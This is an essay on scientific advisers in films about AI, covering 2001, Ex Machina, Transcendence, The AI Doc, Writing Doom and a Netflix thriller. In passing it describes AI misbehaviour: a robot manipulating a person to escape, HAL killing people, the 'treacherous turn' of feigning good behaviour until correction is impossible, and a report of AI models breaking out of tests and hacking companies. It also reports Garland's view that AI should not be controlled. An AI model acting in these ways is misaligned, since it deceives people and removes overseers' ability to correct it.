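Consultants usually start with script vetting, which means reading a finished or nearly finished script for errors. Frank's consultants had some input into the script on 13 of 14 major Hollywood productions. Some went through every page, and others supplied phrases. One producer asked for "five or six lines of technobabble" for astronauts about to land on Mars. On *The X-Files*, Carter would tell Simon what Agent Scully needed to discover, and Simon would think of an experiment that could reveal it.

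Consultants may also coach actors, check sets and answer questions during filming. On *Apollo 13*, the director, Ron Howard, asked Gerry Griffin, a former NASA employee, to stay beside him and point out anything Griffin didn't like. Howard warned that he would probably overrule Griffin once or twice, and he did. Someone on another production phoned its consultant at three in the morning with a question about astronomy.

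Errors are harder to correct after a scene has been shot. One consultant, a space scientist, noticed that a screen meant to show Saturn's moon Titan was showing Venus. The crew had already shot the scene and kept it, though in the final cut the screen was too far away for anyone to tell. Later she objected to rockets whose exhaust plumes went off at odd angles. The director had seen a launch that looked like that, but she worked out that he was remembering a Chinese rocket that had crashed, and he changed the plumes.

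The last stage is publicity, and some studios want a scientist more for this than for the script. One of Frank's consultants joined a press tour with the film's stars, and several gave interviews to CNN. Michael Bay, who directed *Armageddon*, said in its press kit that his biggest challenge was getting NASA's approval. Frank argues that a scientist's prestige helps persuade audiences that a film has some basis in reality. It can do this even if the filmmakers ignored most of the scientist's advice.

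### Pay, credit and confidentiality

Few accounts include how much consultants earn. Some of the consultants Frank interviewed occasionally turned down a fee. The Exchange helps productions for free, but that doesn't show whether productions pay experts who work on a film for longer.

Credits are also a poor guide to how much someone contributed. Mead does not appear in the credits of *2001*. Murray Shanahan, the author Garland wrote to, has said that he "grabbed the title" of scientific adviser on *Ex Machina* and isn't sure he ever officially held it, though Imperial College London, where he was a professor, called him the film's scientific adviser.

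Productions commonly ask people who read an unreleased script to keep it secret. Frank leaves many of his consultants and their films unnamed, which makes their stories hard to check. When Shanahan described a scene cut from *Ex Machina* in 2017, he said it was in the published script, so he wasn't "giving anything away". Historians could learn more by comparing drafts written before and after an adviser read the script, but few of these are public.

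Without drafts, we depend on the accounts of people who have reasons to exaggerate. A director who praises an adviser makes the film sound serious. An adviser who claims a large role gains prestige and perhaps an audience for other work. Publishers Weekly's review of *Lab Coats in Hollywood* says film work can also help scientists and their organisations raise money. Almost all of Frank's consultants praised the filmmakers, and most said the production had followed nearly all of their advice. They may well be right, but they were mostly describing small corrections to films whose basic premise they had accepted.

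### Why plausibility matters more than accuracy

Kirby believes that filmmakers use science only if it serves their own goals, according to Progress Educational Trust's review of *Lab Coats in Hollywood*. The main goal is usually to tell an entertaining story that viewers can believe while they watch. Accuracy often helps, but viewers can also doubt a true detail or be convinced by a false one.

In *Ex Machina*, the head of a search company uses data from people's phones to train a robot. When Garland was raising money for the film, one person involved in the financing doubted that audiences would believe a phone could collect such data, but didn't object to the walking, talking robot. Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance came out after production had begun, and made Garland seem too cautious, if anything.

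Frank describes this kind of believability as "perceptual reality", a term he takes from the film scholar Stephen Prince. The dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park* don't exist, but they have skin like a modern lizard's and move in groups like living animals. The colourful radar images in *Twister* show echoes from trees and buildings, not tornadoes. The filmmakers preferred these images because of how they looked, and only a radar meteorologist would have noticed the difference.

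Kirby uses the term "public science" for facts so widely known that audiences expect a film to get them right, according to North Coast Journal's review of *Lab Coats in Hollywood*. Viewers know that Mars is red and lava is orange, so an expert who corrects such a detail protects the film from ridicule. One director told his consultant that he wanted to pass the "laugh test" at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where engineers had snickered at other films.

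An AI researcher has less of this kind of influence. Viewers have seen real lava on the news, but nobody has seen a superintelligence, and many people's idea of one comes from other films. Frank had a similar problem when he advised a cable television programme about archaeology. The producer wanted a dig like the one in *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, with pith helmets and local people doing the digging. The producer was disappointed to hear that archaeologists usually do their own digging, and the final sketches mixed the two versions. A director who expects a dangerous AI to look like the Terminator may also be disappointed to hear about software with no body and no hatred, and may worry that viewers will think the accurate version is wrong.

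It is also unclear how much audiences care about credible science. Warren Betts, a publicist who recruits scientists for films, told Frank that studios had paid for market research showing that it attracts young viewers, but his job depends on studios believing this. Scientific American's *Prime Suspect* argues that better science won't determine whether a film succeeds at the box office. If that is right, an adviser can't expect to talk a studio out of an exciting but inaccurate scene by arguing that accuracy sells tickets.

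On one volcano film, a consultant told the director that a car crossing molten lava would explode after six seconds. The lead actor agreed that they were stretching the time but said they had to "sell some popcorn", and in the film the car makes it across.

### When advice changed the story

The consultants on *Dante's Peak* (1997) and *Twister* (1996) had more success. The director of *Dante's Peak* gave two volcano experts the finished script and told them to rewrite anything that was wrong. They stayed up all night and wrote about 15 pages of comments. In the script, the head of a volcano observatory was a villainous bureaucrat who ignored the hero's warnings. The experts turned him into a credible scientist with doubts about what the volcano would do, because volcanologists have to make decisions with very limited knowledge.

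The script of *Twister* originally presented the National Severe Storms Laboratory as a rich, corporate villain. The laboratory's staff gave the producer Kathleen Kennedy a tour and showed her equipment held together with wire and duct tape. She immediately promised to change the story, and in the finished film the laboratory has a harmless advisory role. One early scenario also required a tornado that lasted for several days. Consultants explained that this was impossible, and the producers replaced the single tornado with an outbreak of many.

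These cases suggest that timing matters less than whether somebody with power over the story has asked for criticism. The experts on *Dante's Peak* changed a character even though the script was finished, while Mead, who spoke to Kubrick's staff before production, seems to have changed nothing. The tornado film and *Dante's Peak* could also use the corrections without becoming less exciting, because many tornadoes give a film more to show than one, and a sensible opponent can be more interesting than a stupid one. By contrast, the filmmakers had no equally exciting way to follow the advice of the consultant who said that the car would explode.

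The advisers also had a personal interest in some of these changes, which improved the image of their profession. The staff of the storms laboratory kept their employer from being portrayed as the villain. Their corrections seem to have been fair. But an adviser from an AI company could do the same for a fictional AI company, and a director who had consulted nobody else might not know whether the new version was more accurate or just more flattering.

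### Minsky and Good on *2001*

For *2001* (1968), Kubrick had two former NASA scientists as consultants and technical help from more than 65 companies, research organisations and government agencies, according to WorldCat's entry for *Lab Coats in Hollywood*. For the computer HAL 9000, he consulted Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and I. J. Good, who had described the "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

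Minsky later told the computer scientist David Stork that Kubrick had shown him a set for the inside of HAL, decorated with coloured labels. Minsky thought a real computer would look more like a lot of little black boxes, since it could identify its own parts electronically. Kubrick scrapped the set and built a plainer one, which appears in the famous scene where an astronaut floats through HAL while disconnecting it. But by Minsky's account, Kubrick wouldn't tell him what HAL was going to do, so Minsky couldn't advise on why it killed people.

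Good's influence is harder to trace. In his 1965 paper, he wrote that the first machine to surpass human intellect would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. HAL isn't docile, but the film leaves out the idea Good is best known for, that a machine could design a better version of itself.

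The most obvious tribute to both men is in the novel Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the film. In it, Minsky and Good discover in the 1980s how to grow artificial neural networks, which makes machines like HAL possible. This generous credit concerns how people built HAL rather than how they lost control of it.

### Two accounts of *Ex Machina*

In *Ex Machina* (2014), a programmer named Caleb spends a week at the remote home of his employer, Nathan, who wants him to judge whether a robot called Ava is conscious. Ava wins Caleb's sympathy and uses it to escape. The director and his best-known adviser have both described their work together, so we can compare their accounts.

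Garland described the film's origin in 2015, in Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots*. A friend had argued, like the physicist Roger Penrose, that no machine could be conscious. Garland disliked the idea and began reading about AI so he could argue his side. He found Shanahan's *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010), which tries to explain consciousness in physical terms, and thought of the film while trying to understand arguments like those in it.

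He later sent the script to Shanahan and "a couple of other people". He wanted them to challenge it because he regretted not having the science of *Sunshine*, an earlier film he wrote, properly checked, even though the physicist Brian Cox had advised on it.

Shanahan describes a more modest role. In the Y Combinator podcast interview *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), he recalls that Garland emailed him out of the blue and that the script was about 95% complete when he first saw it. They met several times during filming to talk about consciousness and AI, but he corrected only a few phrases. When the film came out, he had told Imperial that his main influence was through the book and that his later advice led to "a few tiny changes".

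Garland and Shanahan agree that the book mattered more than the meetings, but how much it mattered is less certain. Imperial College London's *DoC Academic advises top film director for "Ex Machina" Sci-Fi film* says the book inspired Garland so much that he asked for Shanahan's advice, while Garland himself says it "crystallised" his thinking. Shanahan remembers the email as being about a script Garland was already writing, and Garland told Scientific American that he had been working on the film for about 15 years, which would mean he started long before the book appeared.

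Shanahan sees one of his ideas in the plot. His book draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that we usually treat other people as conscious because of how they behave, without working it out from evidence. Caleb comes to treat Ava this way as he spends time with her. Shanahan said he would "like to think" this came partly from his book, but that only Garland could say.

The clearest change Garland attributes to an adviser concerns the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. One of the script's readers pointed out that Caleb isn't giving Ava a Turing test, because he can see her. Garland kept Ava visible and wrote a speech in which a character admits the problem and explains that the real challenge is whether Caleb will think Ava is conscious even though he knows she is a robot.

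The objection could have undermined the whole premise, but Garland answered it in a few lines and kept the plot. Having a character notice a mistake is an efficient way for a writer to use advice, because it turns the mistake into a subject for discussion. It works less well when the mistake is in the machine's goals, because those drive everything it does.

Garland didn't name the reader who raised this. It was probably not Shanahan, who calls Caleb's challenge "the Garland test" and gives Garland all the credit for it. Adam Rutherford, a geneticist and broadcaster, also advised on the film.

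Shanahan did try to change something larger after seeing an early cut. As Ava leaves the house, she looks back and smiles to herself. He told Garland to remove the smile because it was too human. Shanahan thinks Garland kept it because Garland leans towards the view that Ava is conscious in the way people are, which would explain why she smiles when nobody is watching.

A second decision had a similar effect on the ending. In the script, viewers briefly see and hear the world as Ava does, with sound waves and facial-recognition data moving across the screen, which is described in the directions as "utterly alien". The filmmakers tried this in the early cut, then dropped it, apparently because it didn't work well on screen. Shanahan thinks it would have left viewers much less sure what kind of mind Ava has. Without it, viewers can more easily see her as a woman escaping from a cruel man.

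Garland did let Shanahan write whatever he liked for the code on Caleb's computer screen in one scene, because it made no difference to the story. Garland expected fans to pause the film and read the code, so he told Shanahan to hide a message in it. Shanahan wrote a short program that calculates prime numbers and uses them to print the catalogue number of his own book. Fans found the message within about a day of the film's appearance on a file-sharing network and criticised his programming style.

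Shanahan's modesty makes his account more believable, because a bigger role would have made him a more impressive guest at the film's special screenings and in his many interviews about it. He may have understated his help out of politeness to Garland, a director he admired, but Garland doesn't claim that Shanahan did much more.

Garland also disagreed with AI researchers about whether people should control AI, a disagreement that an adviser could not have settled by explaining technical concepts such as the Turing test. In January 2015 a group of researchers met in Puerto Rico, and many signed a letter saying that AI systems must do what people want. Garland was uncomfortable with this and told Scientific American that a self-aware machine would have rights, and that people shouldn't be trying to control it. Someone who worries about extinction may see Ava's escape as a failure of control,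 but Garland thought the attempt to control her was already wrong.

### Experts on brains, and an expert on the danger

In *Transcendence* (2014), the wife and a friend of a dying AI researcher copy his mind into a computer, where it becomes immensely powerful. The director, Wally Pfister, took advice from Jose Carmena and Michel Maharbiz, engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, who develop ways to connect brains to machines. Their speciality made them a sensible choice for a film about copying a brain, but it had much less to do with whether a superintelligence would be safe.

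The premise also limited what the advisers could change. Jack Paglen's script depended on a computer that could hold a person's mind, so an adviser who objected that nobody knew how to do this would have been objecting to the entire film. Experts can still make such a story more plausible by suggesting suitable equipment and language. If they do it well, viewers may think such a computer is closer to being built than it is.

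Stuart Russell, also at Berkeley, is an expert on the danger itself. The NZ Herald reported in an interview from about the beginning of 2022 that a film director had asked him a couple of years earlier to be a consultant. The director complained that there was too much doom and gloom. It is unclear from this anecdote whether Russell took the job or whether the director already had a script.

Russell's public comments from the same period suggest that he would have partly sympathized with the director. In BBC News' *Reith Lectures*, an interview about the radio lectures he gave in 2021, he said that "a little bit of fear is necessary" because it makes people act before it is too late. He compared this to the fear people ought to have about the climate, rather than a fear that their laptops will murder them. He had already helped make one frightening film, *Slaughterbots*.

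He also said in one of the lectures that AI could bring "a golden age for humanity" if people design it properly, with machines doing much of the work that people do now. In his oceans story, a well-designed system would ask people how they feel about losing oxygen before it did anything to the water. A director tired of doom would like that version, but the story would end before anything went wrong.

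A writer could look for drama among the people who have to build such a machine. In 2015, Imperial asked Shanahan what he would propose to a director who wanted an idea for a film about AI. He said he might suggest one about the struggles of the scientists and engineers. He also said it would be good to show AI in a positive light, as Iain M. Banks did in his Culture novels, where people and very intelligent machines live together in harmony.

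## Filmmakers and AI researchers since 2022

In about 2017, the actor and director Joseph Gordon-Levitt suggested to people in the AI field that someone should make a film about the dangers of AI, and they advised against it. About five years later, several of them told him to go ahead. The resulting thriller, with the working title *2034*, should reach Netflix in 2027. The makers of the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) interviewed more than 40 people about AI on camera, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

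### The advice Gordon-Levitt received

Gordon-Levitt describes both rounds of advice in *I’m directing a Netflix movie about AI*, a post on HitRecord, the creative platform he founded. By 2017 or 2018 he had got to know people who worked on the most advanced AI. Nearly all of them were excited about its benefits and also worried that it could do grave harm. He asked whether someone should make a film to inform the public, and they all discouraged him. Few people were paying attention to AI at the time, and the insiders thought this was probably good because they didn't want more hype, more investment or political polarisation.

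After AI became famous, Gordon-Levitt thought that most of the new discussion did more harm than good, because it served big business or attracted clicks. He went back to some of the people who had discouraged him, and this time they said yes.

Gordon-Levitt started writing towards the end of 2022, mostly by talking to experts from technology companies, universities, government and think tanks. He asked Kieran Fitzgerald, who had co-written *Snowden* with Oliver Stone, to write the script with him, and they outlined a story with the actor and writer Natasha Lyonne. Gordon-Levitt doesn't name the experts or mention anything in the story that came from them, so we can't tell how much they influenced it.

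He also had a close connection to the industry through his wife, Tasha McCauley, who sat on the board of OpenAI until November 2023. She lost her seat when Sam Altman returned as chief executive, five days after his dismissal (Fortune, 2025). Her last year on the board was her husband's first year of work on the script. He doesn't mention her in his post, and they may have kept her work and his film separate, but the marriage is still relevant to where his picture of the industry comes from.

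Gordon-Levitt writes that he disagrees with both "the extreme optimists" and "the extreme pessimists", because he doesn't think anything about AI is inevitable. We can't infer much from this about how dangerous he thinks AI is, since a person could put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 50% and still agree that the outcome depends on what people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are about as pessimistic as anyone, also think that people could prevent extinction by not building superintelligence.

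The trade press first reported on the film in December 2024. Netflix acquired it in October 2025 after what TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt’s AI Thriller Lands at Netflix With Rachel McAdams* calls "a competitive situation", which suggests that other companies wanted it too. Filming began in early May 2026. Most reports say it began in Belgrade, but Dark Horizons' *Five More Join Gordon-Levitt’s AI Thriller “2034”*, published in June, says it began in the UK and that the film is expected in 2027.

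The filmmakers have kept the plot secret. Robinson guesses in *'2034' AI Thriller Starring Rachel McAdams to Begin Filming in May 2026* that the film will probably show AI in a negative light.

Gordon-Levitt began his interviews around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, so more than four years will have passed if the film comes out in 2027. The actors were already on set by the summer of 2026, when AI models were breaking out of tests and hacking real companies. He may have consulted experts again in between, but a film can't cover new developments as quickly as a newspaper can.

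### The case for silence and the case for publicity

The insiders' advice in 2017 makes sense if a warning about AI is also an advertisement for it. A film that warns people AI might kill everyone also tells them that AI might become extremely powerful. Some viewers will want to stop it, but if investors and governments are among those who want to own it, the film could bring in money, speed up the race between companies and leave less time for safety research.

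This had arguably happened once already. Elon Musk, who had warned about AI in 2014, helped found OpenAI the following year, partly because he worried about what Google might do with the technology. OpenAI is now one of the companies that frighten people, and its chatbot, ChatGPT, did more than any other product to start the AI race.

The insiders were right that once AI became famous, investment would surge and opinion would split along political lines, as YouGov's polls now show. But investors were responding to a successful product rather than a film about the risks. Staying quiet about the dangers would not have kept ChatGPT off the market, and it may have left legislators with less time to prepare.

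Staying silent also works only if nearly everyone does it. Musk and Stephen Hawking had made headlines around the world three years before Gordon-Levitt asked his question. An insider who talked him out of a film could reduce the publicity only slightly, and would lose the chance for a careful filmmaker to explain the subject before a careless one did.

The insiders' change of mind was therefore reasonable. In 2017, a major film might have introduced AI to many potential investors, but by the end of 2022 they had all heard of it. Another film would add little to the hype and might improve a conversation that Gordon-Levitt's contacts could no longer prevent.

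Tristan Harris argues most strongly for publicity. He co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the effects of technology, and appears in *The AI Doc*. In SHOOTonline's *Oscar Winners Team In Bid To Make The Definitive AI Documentary* (2026), a reprinted Associated Press article, he argues that humanity can avoid an "antihuman future" only if people see clearly that they are heading towards one. He thinks that if 99% of people understood the basics, they would say, "That doesn't sound good."

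The events of September 2026 support part of Harris's argument. Within about two days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, politicians in Washington and London were talking about extinction, and they probably would not have been if he had left quietly. But Harris also assumes that people who understand the danger will act on it. In The Argument's poll, few of the voters who thought extinction was likely made AI one of their top issues.

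People who dislike alarming films disagree about what harm the films do. After a screening of *The AI Doc* at Dartmouth College in May 2026, a panel of professors agreed that the film amplifies hype and anxiety, which help AI companies by "driving investment, contracts, and adoption", according to Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices*. Gordon-Levitt's contacts had feared something similar in 2017, but the professors were more concerned about present harms and inequality than about a race to superintelligence.

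Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and invests in AI, believes nearly the opposite. In *Why Hollywood Worries About AI*, he predicts that Hollywood's hostility to AI will lead to many more films like *The Terminator*, and that these will discourage people from using AI that would benefit them. Ng spoke on a panel at the 2026 Sundance Film Festival with Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, two producers of *The AI Doc*.

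The professors think fear of AI increases its use and Ng thinks fear reduces it, but neither side offers measurements. Both could be right about different people. An investor who hears that AI could take over the world may buy shares in the company that makes it, while a hospital manager may put off buying its software. A researcher could test this by showing the same film to investors and hospital managers and asking what they would do with a budget.

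Ng also reports that many filmmakers are uncomfortable with AI because companies train models on their work without permission or payment, and that unions fear for their members' jobs. Extinction is not among the reasons Ng gives. A screenwriter who consults an AI researcher may therefore already resent the researcher's industry. Such a writer might be quick to believe the worst about AI companies and slow to accept a researcher's objection that the machine in the script is too hateful.

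### Eighty emails and six replies

*The AI Doc* began with filmmakers who met while campaigning for Oscars in early 2023. Kwan and Wang had made *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, and Daniel Roher had directed *Navalny*, about the Russian opposition leader. They thought they might finish a documentary about AI in a year, but it took almost three.

Roher directed the film with Charlie Tyrell and appears on screen as a worried man whose wife is expecting their first child. He set out to ask what AI is, why it is good, why it is bad and what people need to know. He told the Associated Press that covering all of this was impossible, like trying to fit "outer space or China or the Bible" into 90 minutes. Diane Becker, another producer, said the film was out of date from the minute they started making it.

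The filmmakers dealt with this by explaining the subject to people who knew nothing about it, rather than following daily news. Ted Tremper, a producer who had worked on *The Daily Show*, said that his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, watched the film and understood it. The directors also used drawings from Roher's notebook and stop-motion animation instead of digital-looking images. Handmade pictures don't date as quickly as footage of the latest chatbot, and they avoid the stock image of AI as a robot with red eyes.

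This approach left out a good deal. One viewer complains on Rotten Tomatoes that *The AI Doc* hardly explains how language models work or why they behave as they do. That matters especially for extinction risk, because viewers who don't know that companies train these systems rather than program them line by line will find it hard to see why the companies can't simply correct a dangerous goal.

The other difficulty was getting access to industry leaders. Three weeks after the Oscars, Tremper sent them more than 80 emails, and six people replied. Over the following months he held many off-the-record conversations with them, which built trust and eventually led him to the chief executives. The interview transcripts ran to about 3,300 pages, or more than 30 for each minute of the film.

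### Who speaks in *The AI Doc*

The people interviewed fall roughly into four camps. The table lists some of them.

| Camp | Some of the people interviewed |
|---|---|
| Those who warn of extinction or a similar catastrophe | Eliezer Yudkowsky; Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety; Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project |
| Company leaders | Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind |
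| Enthusiasts | Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE competitions; Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who campaigns for faster AI development |
| Critics of the industry's claims and conduct | the linguist Emily Bender; the AI researcher Timnit Gebru; Karen Hao, author of a book about OpenAI |

The film emphasizes the contrast between hope and fear more than these differences. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, describes it as a battle between "Peril and Potential". The predicted peril is that AI will treat people as road builders treat ants, which they don't hate but destroy when a colony is in the way. The potential includes a personal tutor for every student, a doctor in every home and decades of extra life. Harini Barath, in Dartmouth's article about the screening there, similarly says that the film "careens between hope and concern".

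Roher asks many of the people he meets whether this is a good time to have a child. One answers that there has never been a better time in history, and another calls AI "the last mistake humans will ever get to make". Every camp gives memorable answers that are easy to compare, but they are much less useful for finding out who is right, because a chief executive can answer with a feeling. A question about which test result would make the company stop training a model would be harder to answer, and the answer would be easier to check later.

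Two camps also don't fit well into a contest between hope and fear. Altman and Dario Amodei expect enormous benefits but have also warned of extinction. Bender and Gebru doubt much of what the companies claim AI will be able to do, so they reject predictions of both paradise and apocalypse. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* nevertheless divides the people in the film into believers, such as Altman and Amodei, and critics, such as Harris and Bender. This grouping hides the main disagreement between Harris, who fears that AI will become too powerful, and Bender, who thinks that talk of its power is mostly hype.

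The film's limited running time makes this worse. If 40 people shared its 104 minutes equally, with no animation or scenes of Roher's family, each would get about two and a half minutes. Engadget's reviewer wanted to hear more from Gebru, who connects AI development with "techno-fascism" in Silicon Valley but appears only briefly. Even equal time would have put her at a disadvantage, because an argument most viewers have never heard needs more explanation than one they know from films.

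The most frightening line is Harris's second-hand report that friends of his who work on AI risk think "their kids won't see high school". Tallerico and Engadget's reviewer both quote it. In the part they quote, Harris doesn't identify the friends or give their reasons, so nobody can ask them how likely they think this is. Their view is weaker evidence than Evan Hubinger's estimate, because Hubinger gave his name, a number and a date.

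The film ends with Roher as an "apocaloptimist", someone who believes that AI will be both a disaster and a blessing. He told the Associated Press that he takes comfort in people's ability to steer it between the two. This hopeful ending fits most of the dangers the film covers, such as unemployment and sexual deepfakes, because society can suffer from these and still recover. It fits extinction badly, because nobody would be left to recover or to enjoy the medical advances.

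Tallerico's review also shows how a familiar film can affect what people take from a new one. He writes that a *Terminator*-style rise of the machines is "no longer merely fiction" and introduces the comparison with ants as a description of "sentient" AI, although the comparison doesn't require the machine to be malicious or conscious. An interviewee may have used the word "sentient" too, but Tallerico still discussed the danger partly in terms of *The Terminator* after seeing a film with several AI safety specialists.

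### Questions for the chief executives

The filmmakers worked for years to reach the heads of the AI companies, and some critics thought they did too little with the opportunity. Chuck Bowen, quoted by Rotten Tomatoes, writes that there may be a case for trusting people who grow more powerful every day, but that Roher and Tyrell don't make that case. A viewer on the same page compares the interviews to "guided PR". Another viewer, who was bored by the film and sure there is nothing to fear from AI, found the interviews with "the BIG guys" its most revealing part.

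Tallerico objects that the enthusiasts describe tutors and doctors for everyone without having to explain who would pay for them, even though new technology has usually reached the rich first. Engadget's reviewer also wanted more on the forces behind AI, and prefers Hao's book for that. The reviewer contrasts *The AI Doc* with *Ghost in the Machine*, another 2026 documentary, in which Valerie Veatch traces a connection between eugenics and Silicon Valley.

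These criticisms are fair, because the film wants people to decide how AI should develop, and they can't do that without knowing who decides now. But executives can refuse to take part. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined to appear, and Musk agreed but never turned up, according to Tallerico. More executives might have refused a director with a reputation for hostile interviews, and viewers would then have learned even less about how these men defend themselves.

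The filmmakers could have reduced the problem by using the critics they had already interviewed. If Altman says that AI will make everyone richer, the next scene could show an economist or a labour organiser testing that claim against what has happened so far. The filmmakers could do this in editing, without making the interview hostile.

### A small audience in cinemas

Few people went to see *The AI Doc*, although its distributor, Focus Features, promised audiences "a stark wake-up call". The film opened on 27 March 2026 in 786 cinemas and took $646,020 in its first weekend, according to its page on The Numbers, a box-office database. Takings fell by 61% the next weekend, and the total after two weeks was $1,271,825.

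If an average ticket cost $12, that is about 106,000 tickets, or one for every 2,500 American adults. Cinemas would have sold fewer than 70 each on average over the opening weekend. *The Day After Tomorrow*, the disaster film about climate change, reached about one adult in ten. Harris told the Associated Press that he hoped *The AI Doc* would be an *Inconvenient Truth* for AI, but its cinema audience was far too small for that.

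More people may have watched at home, since the film was available to rent or buy from 14 April, 18 days after it opened, and later streamed on Peacock. Schools, colleges and campaigners can also show it to groups. The Center for Humane Technology offers a discussion guide on its page for *The AI Doc*, alongside a policy programme and an invitation to join a campaign called the Human Movement. Harris has no financial stake in the film, according to the Associated Press, but his organisation uses it to recruit supporters.

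On Rotten Tomatoes, 89% of 53 critics' reviews of the film and 87% of more than 100 verified viewer ratings were positive. These ratings don't measure whether the film changed anyone's mind, because people can enjoy a film that confirms what they already think. One satisfied viewer wrote, "Yes, I'm worried about the future," but may have been just as worried before seeing the film.

A college could find out more cheaply by randomly assigning students to one of two screenings a week apart and surveying all of them in between. The survey should ask how likely they think extinction is and whether they trust the company leaders, since a calm and friendly interview with Altman might affect their trust more than their estimate of the risk.

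### Speaking on camera and advising in private

The experts in *The AI Doc* had a different role from those who talked to Gordon-Levitt. When an expert makes a claim on camera, viewers can consider who is speaking and reporters can check whether the claim is true. A screenwriter may give an adviser's idea to an invented character, and the audience has no way of knowing where it came from.

An engineer who knows that her company skipped a safety test to meet a deadline would probably say nothing about it on camera, or speak in generalities, because describing it would mean accusing her employer in public. In private, she might tell a screenwriter the whole story, and the writer could build a convincing scene in a thriller around it. But viewers couldn't tell whether the incident happened or the writer made it up.

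Documentary interviewees and script advisers also influence a film differently. Someone interviewed for a documentary can choose their words, but not which ones the editor keeps or who contradicts them in the next scene. A script adviser may be able to object to the whole plot before filming, if the writer asks and listens. Tremper's off-the-record conversations were closer to script advising because they could affect whom the filmmakers approached and what they asked, though viewers see only the interviews that followed.

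Gordon-Levitt's post is one account of research for a script, written by the director to announce his film to fans. The experts might remember their conversations with him differently: some may feel that he understood them fully, and others that he ignored points they had explained. He had no reason to list those conversations in an announcement, and any experts who signed confidentiality agreements can't easily describe them.

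Consultations that fail are even less likely to become public. If Gordon-Levitt had given up after the first round of advice, there would be no film and probably no post, and nobody outside the field would know that insiders had discouraged him. Other writers may have received the same advice and followed it. Studios also abandon many scripts, and their advisers' contributions, before announcing them. The public accounts therefore come mainly from people who were pleased with projects that went ahead.

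Documentary makers leave a clearer record of refusals than screenwriters do, because they can make the refusal part of the film. A screenwriter whose emails went unanswered would write the scene without the expert, and the audience wouldn't know. Altman gave Roher an interview but, Fortune (2026) reports, ignored requests from another documentary maker, Adam Bhala Lough. Lough used AI to create a clone of Altman, the "Sam Bot", and put that in his film instead.

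## Who pays for stories about AI, and who releases them

In June 2026 Amazon's film studio gave up a nearly finished drama about Sam Altman, roughly four months after Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in his company, OpenAI. Trade reports confirm both events, but not whether the investment caused the studio's decision. Campaigners who fear AI and companies that sell it both pay for fiction about it, and there is much better evidence of who paid than of what effect the money had.

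### Campaigners behind the camera

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter of March 2023, released *Slaughterbots* with Stuart Russell in November 2017. Both wanted governments to ban autonomous weapons, and Russell appears at the end of the film and tells viewers that the technology already exists. Donations fund the institute, including $10 million that Elon Musk gave in 2015 for AI safety research.

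Campaigners showed the film that month at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, where diplomats were discussing such weapons. It soon passed two million views on YouTube, where it was free to watch. That is roughly 19 views for every ticket *The AI Doc* sold in its first two weeks.

The film had expert advice from the start, but it came from Russell, who already agreed with the campaign. Outside criticism came after the release, when Paul Scharre, the analyst who complained about the influence of the Terminator films, wrote in IEEE Spectrum that governments were unlikely to mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction and that defences against them were possible. Russell and members of the institute published a reply. Readers could judge this argument fairly easily because they knew who had made the film and why.

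Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024) is about the difficulty of putting a superintelligence on screen. An executive wants one as the villain in the next season of a television series. A newly hired writer with a background in machine learning keeps explaining why the heroes would lose, while his colleagues try to get back to what the heroes are doing.

Shepherd, a freelance video editor, made the film for a Future of Life Institute contest about superintelligence, and it won the grand prize. She set it in one room because she had little time. She describes making it in the institute's friendly podcast interview, *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"*, but she is frank about what went wrong.

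She rushed a first draft and sent it to a friend who researches AI safety. He asked for many changes but generally approved of it, and she assumed the script was now accurate. About a week before filming, she showed it to a second reader. He liked it but thought it missed the main point, and without that point the rest didn't really worry him.

The missing point was the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while people can still correct it and stops once they can't. Shepherd admits that she squeezed in a speech comparing humanity to a small child who inherits a billion-dollar company.

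The second reader also doubted lines that the first had praised. Shepherd kept one of them, which she had copied from the institute's summary of its worries about AI on the contest web page. She also kept a remark that ChatGPT "wants to be helpful" because people talk that way, despite an objection that this was a poor description. A director who consults only one adviser could easily miss such disagreements, even among people who share the same fear.

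The sceptic in *Writing Doom*, the head writer, has no technical training. The interviewer asked about adding a machine learning expert who disagreed. Shepherd thought this could be interesting, but that the film had little room for it and viewers might side with the sceptic. She did follow advice to make her expert doubt himself, and he concedes that the arguments are fuzzy. Still, the only character who knows the subject is the one who is afraid. Philip Ball found the same imbalance in the news coverage of September 2026.

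Shepherd worries about this kind of influence. She is wary of making fiction with a message "because it just feels like propaganda", and says she could also have made a film in which the risk doesn't matter. She doubts that short films reach many people, since most go onto YouTube and disappear. The podcast episode about her film had about 4,100 plays on its hosting site after a year.

### Google's gentler machines

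In April 2025, Google announced AI on Screen with Range Media Partners, which manages actors, writers and directors and produces films. They planned to commission short films over 18 months and turn some into features. Google's *A short film program to explore AI on screen* asks for stories about "the complex relationship between humanity and AI", including its ethical dilemmas.

Other accounts describe a narrower aim. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Mira Lane, a senior director at Google, told Variety the films were intended to promote a positive view. The Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood isn’t ready for AI. These people are diving in anyway* (2025) reported that the filmmakers would portray AI "in a less apocalyptic light" than Hollywood does, but would not use it to make the shorts.

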